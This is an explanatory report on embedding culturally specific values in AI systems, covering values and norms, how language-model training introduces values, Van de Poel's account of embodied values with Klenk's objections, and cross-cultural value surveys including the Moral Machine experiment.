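# Embedding Culturally Specific Values in AI Systems

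## Values, norms and culture, and how a language model comes to express them

Embedding culturally specific values in an AI system means building or adjusting the system so that it behaves in line with the values of a particular society or community. This is part of value alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the field into a technical question (how to encode values so that a system reliably does what it ought to do) and a normative one (which values it would be right to encode). Cultural differences complicate both questions, because a developer has to find out what each society values and get one system to respond to the differences, and someone has to decide whose view counts when societies disagree.

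Most current work concerns large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People in many countries ask the same model the same questions, such as whether to lend a brother money, how to turn down a boss's invitation, or what to tell a dying relative. Reasonable people answer these questions differently, and their answers depend partly on the society they grew up in.

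### Values and norms

A value is something good or desirable, such as honesty, safety or loyalty. Psychologists study the values people hold, and Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires are among their most widely used tools. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) describes values as strongly felt beliefs about desirable goals, which people use as standards for judging actions, policies and each other. Values also apply across situations. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among strangers.

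Almost any action serves some values and works against others, so when comparing societies, how people rank their values matters more than which values they hold. Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but leave a person with less pleasure, excitement and independence. Two societies can therefore both value family loyalty and independence and still disagree about whether a daughter should take a job abroad.

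A norm is a rule about what one must, may or must not do in a kind of situation. For example, respect for elders is a value, and "stand up when an elder enters the room" is a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes social norms as informal rules that rest on shared expectations about what people should do. It sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm provided they both expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed.

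Those expectations separate a norm from a common habit. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but this is only a habit, because they would do it whatever their neighbours did. A norm can also exist where nobody acts on it. The article's example is the Ik, hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Turnbull described in 1972. When they were starving, they hunted alone and avoided accepting gifts so that nobody could expect them to share or repay. An observer who recorded only their behaviour would have missed the norm of sharing that explained it.

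We can't infer a society's values from its norms alone, because people may follow a norm that most of them dislike if each expects the others to insist on it. Inferring norms from values is no more reliable. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, point out that endorsing a value does not determine how a person will interpret it, weigh it against other considerations or act on it in a particular case. For example, respect for a father may require silence in one household and frank advice in another.

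### What a society holds and what is right

A good survey can confirm or refute the descriptive claim that most people in a country think children should obey their parents. It can't settle the normative claim that children should obey their parents, which is about how things ought to be. "Normative" covers values as well as norms, so a normative claim need not be about a rule. Everyday language blurs the two kinds of claim. Someone who says "You don't talk about money at dinner" may be reporting a custom or giving an order, and the text that language models learn from contains many examples of both in identical words.

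The distinction matters because a society can be wrong, or at least its members can argue that it is. Some social norms discriminate against women and minorities, and their existence is no evidence in their favour. Individual preferences can be flawed too. Gabriel notes that they can be irrational, malicious or based on false information, and that people who live with poverty or discrimination sometimes lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. A system that aimed to satisfy those lowered hopes would treat the effects of injustice as what people want.

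So a developer who had measured a society's values perfectly would still have to decide whether an AI system should follow them. The claim that a system should follow the values of the society it serves is also normative and needs an argument, even though it may sound like neutral deference.

### What "culture" means, and why researchers use countries

In 1952 the anthropologists Kroeber and Kluckhohn found 164 definitions of culture (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016, *Does Country Equate with Culture?*). Most definitions describe culture as a fairly stable mix of values, beliefs, norms, traditions and artifacts that a population shares, though writers differ in which part they stress.

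Some researchers use "culture" to mean practices. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) include in these both heritage (art, music, food) and the ways people deal with each other, such as how one speaks in a meeting. Others use the word to mean shared priorities, as cross-cultural management research mostly has since 1980, when the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede published *Culture's Consequences*, a comparison of work-related values across countries. Taras and colleagues write that after that book, research on culture effectively became research on values, usually by questionnaire.

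Culture can also mean a community and its setting. Yao and colleagues treat it as the social and institutional environment in which people grow up and act, and they use the cultural community as a unit between the individual and humanity. They reason that individual preferences cannot determine appropriate behaviour in a social situation, which also depends on relationships and on what others expect. For example, if someone asks an assistant how to address a future mother-in-law, the right answer depends on what she expects as well as on the user's own preferences.

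AI researchers seldom say which of these meanings they are using. Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined the term. Instead, researchers in effect treated culture as whatever their datasets covered, such as food, religious practice or moral opinion. A high score on a quiz about a culture's festivals shows that a model knows about those festivals, but not that it knows how people in that culture rank family against career.

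The same review borrows from anthropology a distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description records what members of a group believe or do, as an outsider sees it, for example that they refuse a gift twice before accepting it. A thick description adds their own account of why they do it and what the situation means to them. One needs those reasons to handle a case the description doesn't cover, such as a gift from an employer.

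Most of the papers in the review defined the population by geographical region, language or both, and the region was very often a country. This was partly for convenience, since Hofstede's published scores gave researchers ready-made numbers for each nation, and value surveys, the standard questionnaires given to samples in many countries, also report by country. A better reason is that schools, laws, media and economic conditions have historically stopped at borders, so people within a country share many of the influences that form values.

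According to Taras and colleagues, country can stand in for culture only if people within a country hold similar values and people in different countries hold different ones. These conditions can easily fail where colonial powers drew the borders. Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two adjoining colonies for administrative convenience, and older tribal histories and traditions often outweigh national institutions there. In some regions, people on both sides of a border share a culture, while several different cultures exist within it. Even when a national average is correct, treating it as a description of each citizen is an error, known as the ecological fallacy.

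In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues defend the nation as a unit for studying culture. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so variation among individuals does not count against using nations, and that averaging over many people removes random noise and leaves a nation's central tendency. This seems a fair defence for someone comparing whole nations, but it helps less with a chat assistant, which answers one person at a time. That person belongs to several cultures at once (a region, a religion, a profession, a class), and any of them may be the relevant one for the question.

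### How a language model is made

Training follows a fairly standard order. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the stages as data acquisition, pretraining, fine-tuning and preference tuning, followed by inference, which is the use of the model. The developer starts with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random.

In pretraining, the network receives a very large body of text and predicts the next word or fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, a training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Values enter at this stage through the text, so they depend on which languages and groups produced most of it and on what the developer chose to filter out. The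 text includes statements about what people value, as well as people arguing, advising and apologising in ways that express their values without naming them.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers. The developer supplies prompts, each with a target answer, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more probable. If a prompt describes a quarrel with a father, the target answer has to take some position on it, even if only through its tone or the options it mentions. This stage therefore introduces the values of whoever writes the answers, along with those in the guidelines they follow.

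In preference tuning, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments by scoring each answer. The developer then adjusts the language model toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The result depends on who the raters are and how the developer handles disagreement among them.

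The mathematics of this stage does not preserve disagreement among raters. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the standard formula for the ideal outcome. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × r), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly reward counts against the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose a base model gives two answers equally often, one deferring to the family and one to the individual, and a slight majority of raters prefers the second, so that its reward is higher by 0.2. With β at 1, the model gives the majority's answer about 55% of the time. With β at 10 the figure is 88%, and with β at 25 it is over 99%, even though the raters were nearly evenly split.

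After training, a model's parameters stay fixed, and only the text it receives during use can change what it expresses. The company that deploys the model can write standing instructions, and users add their own messages. Either can name a society or describe a person. *CALM* (2026), a proposal for culturally aware models, divides earlier attempts at cultural alignment into two groups. One group puts culture into the parameters through pretraining or fine-tuning data, often assuming that culture is static and that developers can specify it fully in advance. The other supplies a cultural perspective through the prompt. A prompt can change with every conversation, but it can only draw on what the model learned in training.

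Some developers also write down the values they intend their models to have. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is a long statement of the values and behaviour that the company wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it at several points in training. Claude models draw on it to produce practice conversations, example answers and rankings of possible answers, which can serve as training data for later models. The company's alignment training also includes a range of training environments, as well as documents that accord with the constitution. A developer's values can therefore shape a model's behaviour even if no outside rater has chosen them. However, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

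### Three things "capturing a society's values" can mean

People say a model "captures" a society's values when it describes them correctly on request, acts on them by default when nobody has mentioned a society, or acts on them when told which society is concerned. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another.

A language model can describe a society's values accurately and still give advice that reflects different ones. Suppose most people in a society expect adult children to make large decisions together with their parents. When a student asks a model what people there think about this, it describes their view and their reasons correctly. Later, a 25-year-old from that society asks the same model whether to take a job abroad that her parents oppose, without mentioning where she lives. The model replies that it is her life, and that she should work out what she wants and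 then tell her parents kindly. This advice ranks her independence above her family's say. Text from pretraining can supply the description, while example answers and raters' preferences have shaped the advice.

Suppose she now adds where she lives and asks for advice that people there would find sensible. It is a separate question whether the model changes its answer, and whether her neighbours would recognise the new one. Dierking and colleagues use the term in-context steerability for a model's ability to faithfully adopt a stated perspective when explicitly instructed to. They contrast it with default behaviour, the model's response to a neutral prompt. Neither can be inferred from the other, so a model may lean strongly one way by default and still be fully steerable. They give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan,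 then switches to a vegan one.

On that view, a one-sided default is tolerable as long as users can override it. But few people asking about their parents think to name the society whose expectations they live under, the way a vegan would mention being vegan, and those whom the default already suits never have to. Inferring the user's country can also go wrong. The 25-year-old may have written to an assistant precisely because she disagrees with her neighbours, and a model that answered according to her country would be applying a national average that does not fit her.

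Even a perfectly steerable model needs a target, and the members of a society rarely all agree. Yao and colleagues therefore define cultural value alignment as a match between the model's responses, across many culturally sensitive situations, and the distribution of value judgments within the community. If seven in ten people in the woman's society would side with her parents and three in ten with her, a model that always sided with the parents would agree with the majority but fail to match the distribution.

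Which sense matters depends on the use. A historian or a translator may need only accurate description. That is not enough for an assistant that gives advice, or to support a claim that designers have built a value into a system. On one philosophical account, a system embodies a value only if it furthers that value when properly used, and does so because its designers built it to. An accurate summary of what a society thinks about filial duty does not meet that condition, because describing a value does not by itself further it.

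## When an AI system embodies a value: Van de Poel's account

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, of Delft University of Technology, proposed this account in 2020. Public bodies had begun to publish lists of values for AI. An EU expert group, for example, had asked for respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Van de Poel wanted a way to check whether a particular system respects such values. *Can technology embody values?* (Kroes and van de Poel, 2014) had given a definition for single artifacts, and he extended it to systems that combine software, people and rules.

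### Being valued and being valuable

Van de Poel holds that something has value if there are good reasons to favour it, for instance to admire, protect or use it. If a painting is beautiful, we have reason to admire it even if nobody does. He rejects the simpler view that a value is whatever people value, because people sometimes value things that are not valuable, even when they know they should not, and fail to value things that are.

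A survey that finds wide support for obedience to parents therefore does not show that there is good reason for it, and an AI system could match the survey exactly without embodying anything valuable in Van de Poel's sense. The survey is still some evidence that good reasons exist, since people who depend on relatives for housing or for care in old age may know reasons for obedience that an outsider overlooks, but someone has to find and judge those reasons.

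Some reasons to favour a thing have nothing to do with the thing itself. If you promise to give a friend your watch, your promise gives you a reason to guard it against thieves. Philosophers call this the wrong-kind-of-reasons problem. For Van de Poel, a system embodies a value only if the reasons to favour the system originate in the system itself.

### Intended, embodied and realized value

This requirement rules out judging a system by the values its designers intended or by the values realized in its use. Designers can aim at safety and still build something dangerous. The values realized in use become visible only once the system is in operation, and some of them result from misuse or bad luck. For example, a single fatal crash, perhaps in freak conditions, does not prove that a self-driving car is unsafe.

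An embodied value is one that the designers intended and that the system realizes when people use it properly. It can differ from the intended value if the design is poor, and from the realized value if people use the system in ways nobody foresaw.

When the realized value differs from the intended one, the right response depends on the cause. If the system does embody the intended value, changing how people use it may be enough. If it does not, someone has to change the design. If the problem is an unforeseen side effect, the designers may have to revise the values they design for, for example by adding fair treatment when a system turns out to discriminate. Design therefore continues after release, and users and operators can take part in it.

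*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two AI ethics conferences, applied the three categories to research on trustworthy AI and found a significant gap between them. In one example, developers add explanations to a system to make it more trustworthy, but the explanations can lead users to believe without justification that it is trustworthy.

### Two linked conditions

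An artifact embodies a value V if it meets two conditions:

1. Its designers designed it for V.
2. Its use is conducive to V, meaning that it achieves V or contributes to it under appropriate circumstances.

The first condition must also be the reason the second holds. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers designed it to protect people from floods, and it protects them because of that design. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because its makers designed it for cutting bread. A faulty pacemaker does not embody well-being because, although its makers designed it for the patient's well-being, it does not contribute to it.

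The contrast between dike and knife goes back to the 2014 chapter, where it serves a slightly different point. Tollon (2021) explains in *Artifacts and affordances* that a knife may help someone stay healthy by cutting their food, but we can fully describe the knife's function without mentioning health. Describing what a sea dike is for, however, requires mentioning safety. So an artifact does not embody every good thing its use leads to.

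A recommender system, such as the program that picks videos for a user, is a harder case for the definition. Suppose its designers only wanted to serve customers, but it steadily gives people more of the opinions they already hold. It then contributes to untruth and to a lack of respect for others. Under the definition it embodies neither, because its designers intended neither. Van de Poel admits that this might seem mistaken, but he keeps the intention condition. Without it, the bread knife would embody killing, and artifacts in general would embody far too many values, since people can misuse almost anything.

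Van de Poel faults the designers for what they fail to do. Once a harm occurs systematically, they can no longer excuse themselves by saying that they did not intend it. They are then obliged to redesign the system for the opposite, positive value, and until they do, the system fails to embody a value that it should. This seems right about responsibility, though it is a slightly odd explanation to give someone whom the system has misled for years.

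Van de Poel treats an artifact as a physical structure together with a use plan, which describes how to use the artifact to achieve some goal. A user can therefore redesign an artifact without changing it physically, by working out a new use plan and passing it on to others. The redesigned artifact may then embody a new value. Departing from the plan for private reasons does not change the artifact.

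### The parts of an AI system

Any system that combines technology with people contains artifacts, human agents and institutions. Van de Poel argues that AI systems also contain artificial agents and technical norms. The table lists all five, using a chat assistant as the example. The example is not Van de Poel's.

| Component | What it is | Example | Can it embody a value? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
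| Technical artifact | A physical object with a use plan | The user's phone | Yes |
| Human agent | A person who uses, operates or designs the system | A user, a rater | No, people have values |
| Institution | A rule for people, resting on shared expectations | The guidelines that raters follow | Yes |
| Artificial agent | A program or robot that acts and adapts on its own | The language model | Yes |
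| Technical norm | A rule in code that governs artificial agents | A filter that blocks certain answers | Yes |

Institutions include laws, social norms and conventions. A full legal rule specifies who it applies to, what they must or may do, under what conditions, and the penalty for breaking it. For example, car drivers must drive on the right in the Netherlands or the police will fine them. A norm such as "greet your neighbours" has no explicit penalty. A shared strategy, such as keeping right on a busy pavement, has neither a penalty nor a "must", and people follow it because it suits them.

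An institution embodies a value if people designed it for that value and the value comes about when everyone concerned follows it. The Dutch traffic rule embodies safety, and the greeting norm embodies politeness. Nobody formally drew up the greeting norm, so Van de Poel has to stretch the word "design" to cover it. He says that people typically bring such norms into being, implicitly or explicitly, to serve politeness. This makes the intention condition easier to meet than it first appears. If neighbours can design a norm without coordinating, the thousands of people whose choices shape a language model may also have designed its habits.

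Human agents can have values and can embed them in things, but Van de Poel thinks it is a category mistake to say that a person embodies a value. People can also step back from their role in a system and judge it. This is a risk for the designers, because people may ignore instructions, but it is also useful when something happens that the instructions do not cover.

Artificial agents can embody values but cannot embed them in other things, because they have no intentions. Whether a particular agent embodies any values depends on how it came to act as it does. Van de Poel uses a classification by the philosopher James Moor to separate the cases. A program embodies values if programmers built it to behave according to them, but not if it merely has ethical effects that nobody designed.

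Another kind of artificial agent can represent values and reason about them. If designers build such an agent top-down, from an ethical theory or a system of values, it typically embodies some values from the start. If it learns its values bottom-up, from its environment, it initially embodies none and may pick up bad values along with good ones. Van de Poel doubts that anyone can build an artificial agent with consciousness, free will and moral agency.

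Because artificial agents adapt, they can also lose values. An agent disembodies a value it once embodied if it adapts itself so that it no longer furthers that value under normal circumstances. Adapting may also help an agent uphold a value in a situation its designers did not foresee.

Technical norms play the same role for artificial agents that institutions play for people. Designers can write these norms in advance, or the agents can learn them from their environment and from each other. A programmer can in principle make software follow a rule without exception, which nobody can do with people. Doing so isn't always wise, because following the law, for example, requires interpretation and attention to the situation.

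### From the parts to the whole system

On a strict reading of the definition, a system embodies V if the whole system was designed for V, and V comes about when the people and artificial agents in it follow the relevant use plans and rules. Few systems meet the first requirement, because systems usually grow out of older ones and no one designs them from top to bottom.

On Van de Poel's account, an AI system embodies a value V if it is conducive to V because of the components that people designed for V. Not every component has to embody the value, and the people in the system need not hold it personally. An existing system can therefore come to embody a value after someone redesigns a single part. However, a system does not embody V if it furthers V only for reasons unrelated to the part designed for it.

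AI systems acquire many of their features after release, so Van de Poel concludes that people, not software alone, have to keep monitoring the values a system realizes and redesign it when necessary. *Values in the Wild* (2025) shows what such monitoring can look like for a language model. It sorted the values expressed in real conversations into categories. Social values, such as harmony and community welfare, made up 21.4% of all instances, and personal values, such as autonomy and personal growth, made up 11.1%. Figures like these describe realized values, but determining whether anyone intended those values, or whether they suit the people in the conversations, requires other evidence.

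He also suggests that designers who want to embed a value should sometimes work on the technical norms that govern an artificial agent instead of on the agent itself. They might make some of these norms unchangeable so that the system cannot disembody the value as it evolves. This works best where a value translates easily into a rule. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out that embedding context-dependent values in rules requires designers to specify an exhaustive set of conditions and decide in advance which value takes priority in a conflict. A norm against revealing passwords is fairly easy to write this way, but one about when an adult daughter should defer to her parents would need a very long list of exceptions.

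### Klenk's objections and the affordance account

Michael Klenk, another philosopher of technology, argues against using designers' intentions to identify an artifact's value. One problem is that we often can't know them. A designer may choose wood because it is cheap, local, healthy or pleasant to touch, and we can't tell which from the finished object. Design documents help if they survive, but a second maker could copy the object exactly and write down quite different intentions. If intentions determined value, the two physically identical objects would embody different values.

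Klenk's other main objection is that embodied values could hardly ever change. The designers' intentions are in the past, so their contribution to the artifact's value is fixed. The artifact can lose a value if it stops working, but it cannot gain one. Yet people constantly find new purposes for things, such as using portable cassette players to listen to sermons. Klenk also asks whose intentions count when an artifact has several designers who disagree.

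He proposes to replace intentions with affordances, the actions that an artifact makes possible for particular users in particular circumstances. A chair affords sitting, but it affords lifting only to someone strong enough. On his account, an artifact embodies a value if, under certain conditions, it gives some group of people an ability that there is reason to welcome or oppose. An assault rifle lets people kill easily, so it embodies a negative value whatever its designer intended.

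The account must then deal with unlikely weapons such as the bread knife. Even a spoon affords killing in a sense, and Klenk mentions a comic film in which a murderer uses one and needs years to finish. He answers that we should weigh how many people gain the ability to kill, how likely they are to succeed and how normal the circumstances are. By these criteria, a spoon is practically harmless, but the answer depends on the idea of normal circumstances, which Klenk does not think anyone can define without making value judgments.

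Affordances also depend on culture. Klenk recalls the Europeans stranded in Greenland who could not hunt with the local tools because they didn't know how to use them. The tools did afford hunting, but the newcomers could not make use of that affordance. Similarly, advice on how to refuse a marriage proposal politely may be useful only to someone who knows the local customs.

Van de Poel can answer some of these objections. Use plans let him explain change, because people who develop a new use for an artifact and teach it to others have redesigned it. On his view, the people who spread the use of cassette players for sermons would count as designers. He also accepts that physically identical objects can embody different values if their use plans differ. He thinks that giving up intentions would leave artifacts embodying too many values. Klenk's weighing of circumstances reduces that worry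 but leaves it unclear which values an artifact embodies. Tollon agrees with Klenk's objections but finds Klenk's account insufficient too, and proposes grading affordances by their force and asking whether they are meaningful to the user.

Intentions are easier to know for some AI systems than for an old chair. Anthropic, for example, has published the values it intends for its models. But a published document covers only part of what shapes a model, and it's hard to find out what thousands of raters and the writers of web pages had in mind. An auditor studying a model's effects on its users can start from what it makes easy or difficult for them, though intentions become important when someone asks who is responsible.

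### Values that change after the design

Klenk also objects that what people have reason to favour may change after the designers have finished. In *Understanding technology-induced value change*, Van de Poel (2022) summarises a theory of how values change that he developed with Olya Kudina. It draws on the American philosopher John Dewey and treats values as tools that people carry over from earlier experience and use to judge new situations. When existing values don't deal well with a new moral problem, people may adjust them or make new ones.

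Sometimes the adjustment applies only to one setting. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, made people near the wearer uneasy even when it was not recording. They came to include personal space in what they meant by privacy in that setting, but the general idea of privacy did not change. Sometimes the new understanding spreads, as when people who had lost jobs over old photographs challenged the assumption that the internet should remember everything, and a general "right to be forgotten" followed. Sometimes a new value appears. Sustainability became a value of its own around the 1980s, in response to the tension between economic growth and environmental damage.

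A design can therefore become outdated even if nobody made a mistake. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of wind turbines, which engineers designed primarily for sustainability and whose noise has since become an issue. According to TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, fake news and polarization have made truth and harm prevention new considerations in deciding which messages to allow on social media. Van de Poel's *Design for value change* (2018) proposes technical features that help with such changes, including adaptability and flexibility.

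If values are tools for dealing with moral problems, as the Deweyan theory holds, societies that have faced different problems may have good reasons to hold different values. A society without public pensions, for example, may have reasons to value support for ageing parents that a society with generous pensions lacks. Van de Poel does not develop this point in his summary.

In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023), van de Poel discusses systems that keep learning after release. Nobody can foresee all the ways they will develop, so he wants people to be able to notice a bad development and reverse it. He therefore proposes meta-values, which apply to how a system evolves rather than to its individual decisions. His candidates are reversibility, adaptability, accountability and transparency. For example, a system might store earlier versions of itself so that its operators can return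 to one.

Van de Poel wants designers to build these meta-values in permanently. He considers doing the same with fairness and the avoidance of harm, since it's hard to imagine wanting an unfair or harmful system, but decides against it because what counts as fair or harmful depends much more on context, and is more open to future change, than what counts as reversible. He also argues, partly for democratic reasons, that users should be able to adapt a system to priorities its designers did not share. His approach leaves more freedom for local values than a design that settles everything in advance, but it leaves open who in a society should use that freedom.

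### Whether values are in systems at all

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for embodied values. In *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, Pitt (2014) discusses the story that the New York official Robert Moses had low bridges built over a Long Island road to keep buses, and with them inner-city residents, away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt argues that even if it is true, the blueprint shows only the bridge's height, and nobody can point to the prejudice in it. He concludes that only people have values.

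This argument against Van de Poel seems too quick. A dike's safety isn't one of its stones either, but we can still say the dike is safe because of how engineers built it. Pitt's other question, whose value an artifact is supposed to embody, is harder to answer. His university's football stadium stands for prestige to some people and for a professional career to its players. Every artifact results from many decisions that involve values, and he sees no principled way to pick out one.

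Critics who hold that technology and society shape each other, a view known as co-production, take values to be whatever people regard as important, and stress that people keep reinterpreting them. On this view, values are not fixed, so a programmer could not put them into code. People attribute values to a system because of what it does in their society, and they attribute different ones. For example, many Israelis see the Iron Dome missile defence system as protecting lives, while others see it as an instrument of domination.

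They support this with an experiment by the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who ran an advertisement for science and engineering jobs on a social network. The advertisement was worded to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. The network auctioned each opportunity to show an advertisement, and advertisers bid more for younger women because they are prized customers, so a program that kept costs down showed the job advertisement to more men. The bias came from code, prices and ideas about who buys things combined, so reading the code alone would not have revealed it.

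The critics also ask what happens to a value that the Iron Dome embodies when the enemy finds a way through. Van de Poel has a fairly good answer, since a system can embody protection under normal circumstances and fail to realize it under unusual ones. His account also includes institutions and people, so he doesn't claim that values are simply in the code. The deeper disagreement is that the critics use "value" to mean what people regard as important, while Van de Poel uses it to mean what there is reason to favour. If people's interpretations of a system change, the critics would say its value has changed, but Van de Poel would say so only if the reasons had changed as well.

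### A cultural lean that nobody intended

Van de Poel's 2020 account does not deal with chat assistants, and its application to them here is this report's own. Suppose the 25-year-old from the earlier example asks a model whether to accept a job abroad against her parents' wishes. The model tells her to put her own wishes first, as it tells almost everyone else, wherever they live, and nobody at the company decided that it should. Researchers have measured cultural leanings in current models, and according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a model absorbs the cultural assumptions of its training text whether or not anyone intends it.

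After pretraining, the model tends to put independence above family, but it does not embody this as a value, because it learned the tendency from its training data and no one designed it to have it. The recommender system also has regular effects that nobody intended.

Later stages of training make the case less clear. If the company tells its raters to prefer answers that respect the user's autonomy, it has designed the model for autonomy, and the model embodies that value if it furthers autonomy because of that design. Still, no one may have intended the model to rank autonomy above the family's say. Van de Poel's definition considers one value at a time, whereas societies differ largely in how they rank shared values. One could treat a ranking as something a system embodies, but one would then need reasons to favour that ranking.

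Whether the company has to correct the lean depends on whether it does harm. It isn't enough to show that most people in the woman's society would have given different advice, since what they value may not be valuable. A better argument would be that the advice ignores what she would lose in her society by breaking with her parents, or that one company is pushing people in many societies toward the same ranking without having asked them. The woman might welcome the advice. But if some such argument succeeds and the harm is systematic, the company has a duty to redesign the system, even if nobody intended the lean.

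Suppose the company accepts this and tries to give the family's say the weight there is reason to give it in her society. Under Van de Poel's conditions, the company must have aimed at this result, and the assistant, when used properly, must give suitable advice because of what the company did. Accurately describing local expectations is therefore not enough, and neither is giving advice that suits the society only because much of the training text happened to come from there. To show that the company's work led to the suitable advice, one would compare the assistant with the same model without the change.

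The conditions also apply to prompts. If the woman mentions her country in one message, she affects only the values realized in that conversation. A family counselling service that writes standing instructions for all its clients creates a new use plan. Under the relaxed definition, if the instructions work, the service's system can embody a value that the underlying model does not. A model with fixed parameters cannot disembody a value by retraining itself, but the developer can replace it with a version that responds differently to the same instructions, so the service would have to test its system again.

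Van de Poel's account does not settle whose values the company should aim at. The definition starts from a value V that the designers have already chosen, and it gives the people the system affects no special role in that choice. The company could design a system that embodies the values behind either the majority or the minority view in the woman's society, provided there is reason to favour those values.

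Van de Poel's account also does not settle how to interpret a value locally. Engineers would mostly agree on whether a dike keeps the water out, but households may read "respect for parents" differently. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that systems which take values from plain text are open to interpretive drift, because nothing constrains what counts as a value or how values relate to each other. Law, by contrast, has precedents and procedures for interpretation. If the company writes "respect for parents" into its instructions, someone has to decide which household's reading applies before anyone can judge whether the assistant furthers the value.

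## What differs between societies, and what that does to a specification

A company that writes "respect for parents" into an assistant's instructions may find that people in some society don't hold the value at all. More likely, they hold it but rank it lower when it conflicts with something else. Or they rank it just as high but expect different conduct from a respectful son or daughter. The company would have to change its list of values in the first case, its priorities in the second and its rules of conduct in the third, so it needs to know which of these differences research on people has found.

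### What the value surveys measure

The World Values Survey has questioned adults in waves since 1981, usually at least a thousand per country, about religion, family, work, politics and trust. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed some of the answers into two axes. One runs from traditional values (religion, obedience and deference to authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (putting economic and physical security first) to self-expression values (such as tolerance and taking part in politics). On their map of national averages, Sweden is very secular and very self-expressive, Japan is very secular but less self-expressive, and the United States is self-expressive but more traditional than most rich countries.

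Schwartz sorts values by the goal they express into ten types: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values are easy to pursue together and opposite values tend to conflict, as self-direction does with conformity and tradition. Because people tend to rate most values as important, Schwartz subtracts each person's average rating to show their priorities. He and Anat Bardi found similar priorities in most countries, with benevolence, self-direction and universalism near the top and power, tradition and stimulation near the bottom.

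Hofstede built his dimensions from questionnaires that employees of one company, IBM, filled in around 1970. The original four are power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism versus collectivism, masculinity versus femininity (roughly, competition versus care and modesty) and uncertainty avoidance. He later added long-term orientation and indulgence. Using one employer kept occupation fairly constant across countries, but IBM's staff were not typical of their countries' populations.

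The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers only moral concerns. It is based on the theory that people everywhere share a few innate moral concerns, which cultures develop differently. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) reports that critics of the original five-part version objected that it was tailored to Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) populations and treated fairness too simply. Atari and colleagues (2023) therefore wrote a new version in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, first testing a pool of items on 840 people in the United States and India. The final version, whose development involved 25 populations, uses 36 items to measure care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. It replaces the old category of fairness with equality, the idea that everyone should have the same opportunities and resources, and proportionality, the idea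 that people should be rewarded according to what they contribute.

All these instruments measure how important people say a value is, but a person's questionnaire profile is only weakly linked to their priorities in concrete cases. Whether questionnaires written for people suit language models is a separate question.

### How much people within a country differ

National averages hide a lot of disagreement. Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values was within countries rather than between them.

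It is tempting to conclude that differences between countries are negligible, but 20% can be a lot. Suppose we ask people in two countries of equal size whether adult children should obey their parents, and 72% agree in one country and 28% in the other. For a yes-or-no question like this, about 80% of the variation still lies within the two countries. Yet the majorities are on opposite sides, and a law or a school curriculum that suited one country would suit the other badly. (Hofstede's scales aren't yes-or-no questions, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.)

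Even so, an assistant that guessed each user's view from their country would be wrong about 28% of users. On a question where 60% of people in one country and 40% in the other held a given view, it would be wrong about 40% of users.

### The Moral Machine

Researchers can also present people with a case and see what they choose. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) did this with an online game about self-driving cars. The car's brakes have failed, and the player chooses who dies. For example, staying on course would kill three elderly pedestrians crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the three passengers, one of them a boy. The researchers varied nine factors at once, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They collected almost 40 million decisions from over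 2 million people in 233 countries and territories.

For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often players spared characters with one attribute than with the other, averaging over everything else. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones, so players chose the young in roughly three cases out of four. Nearly half a million players also filled in a survey about themselves. Age, education, gender, income, politics and religion slightly changed the strength of some preferences, but none of them reversed a preference.

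To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 players, gave each a score on the nine factors and let an algorithm group countries with similar scores. Three clusters emerged:

| Cluster | Countries include | Compared with the other clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western | North America and many European countries | Closer to the middle on sparing the young and people of higher status |
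| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for sparing the young and people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for sparing the young, women, the fit and people of higher status, and a weaker one for humans over pets |

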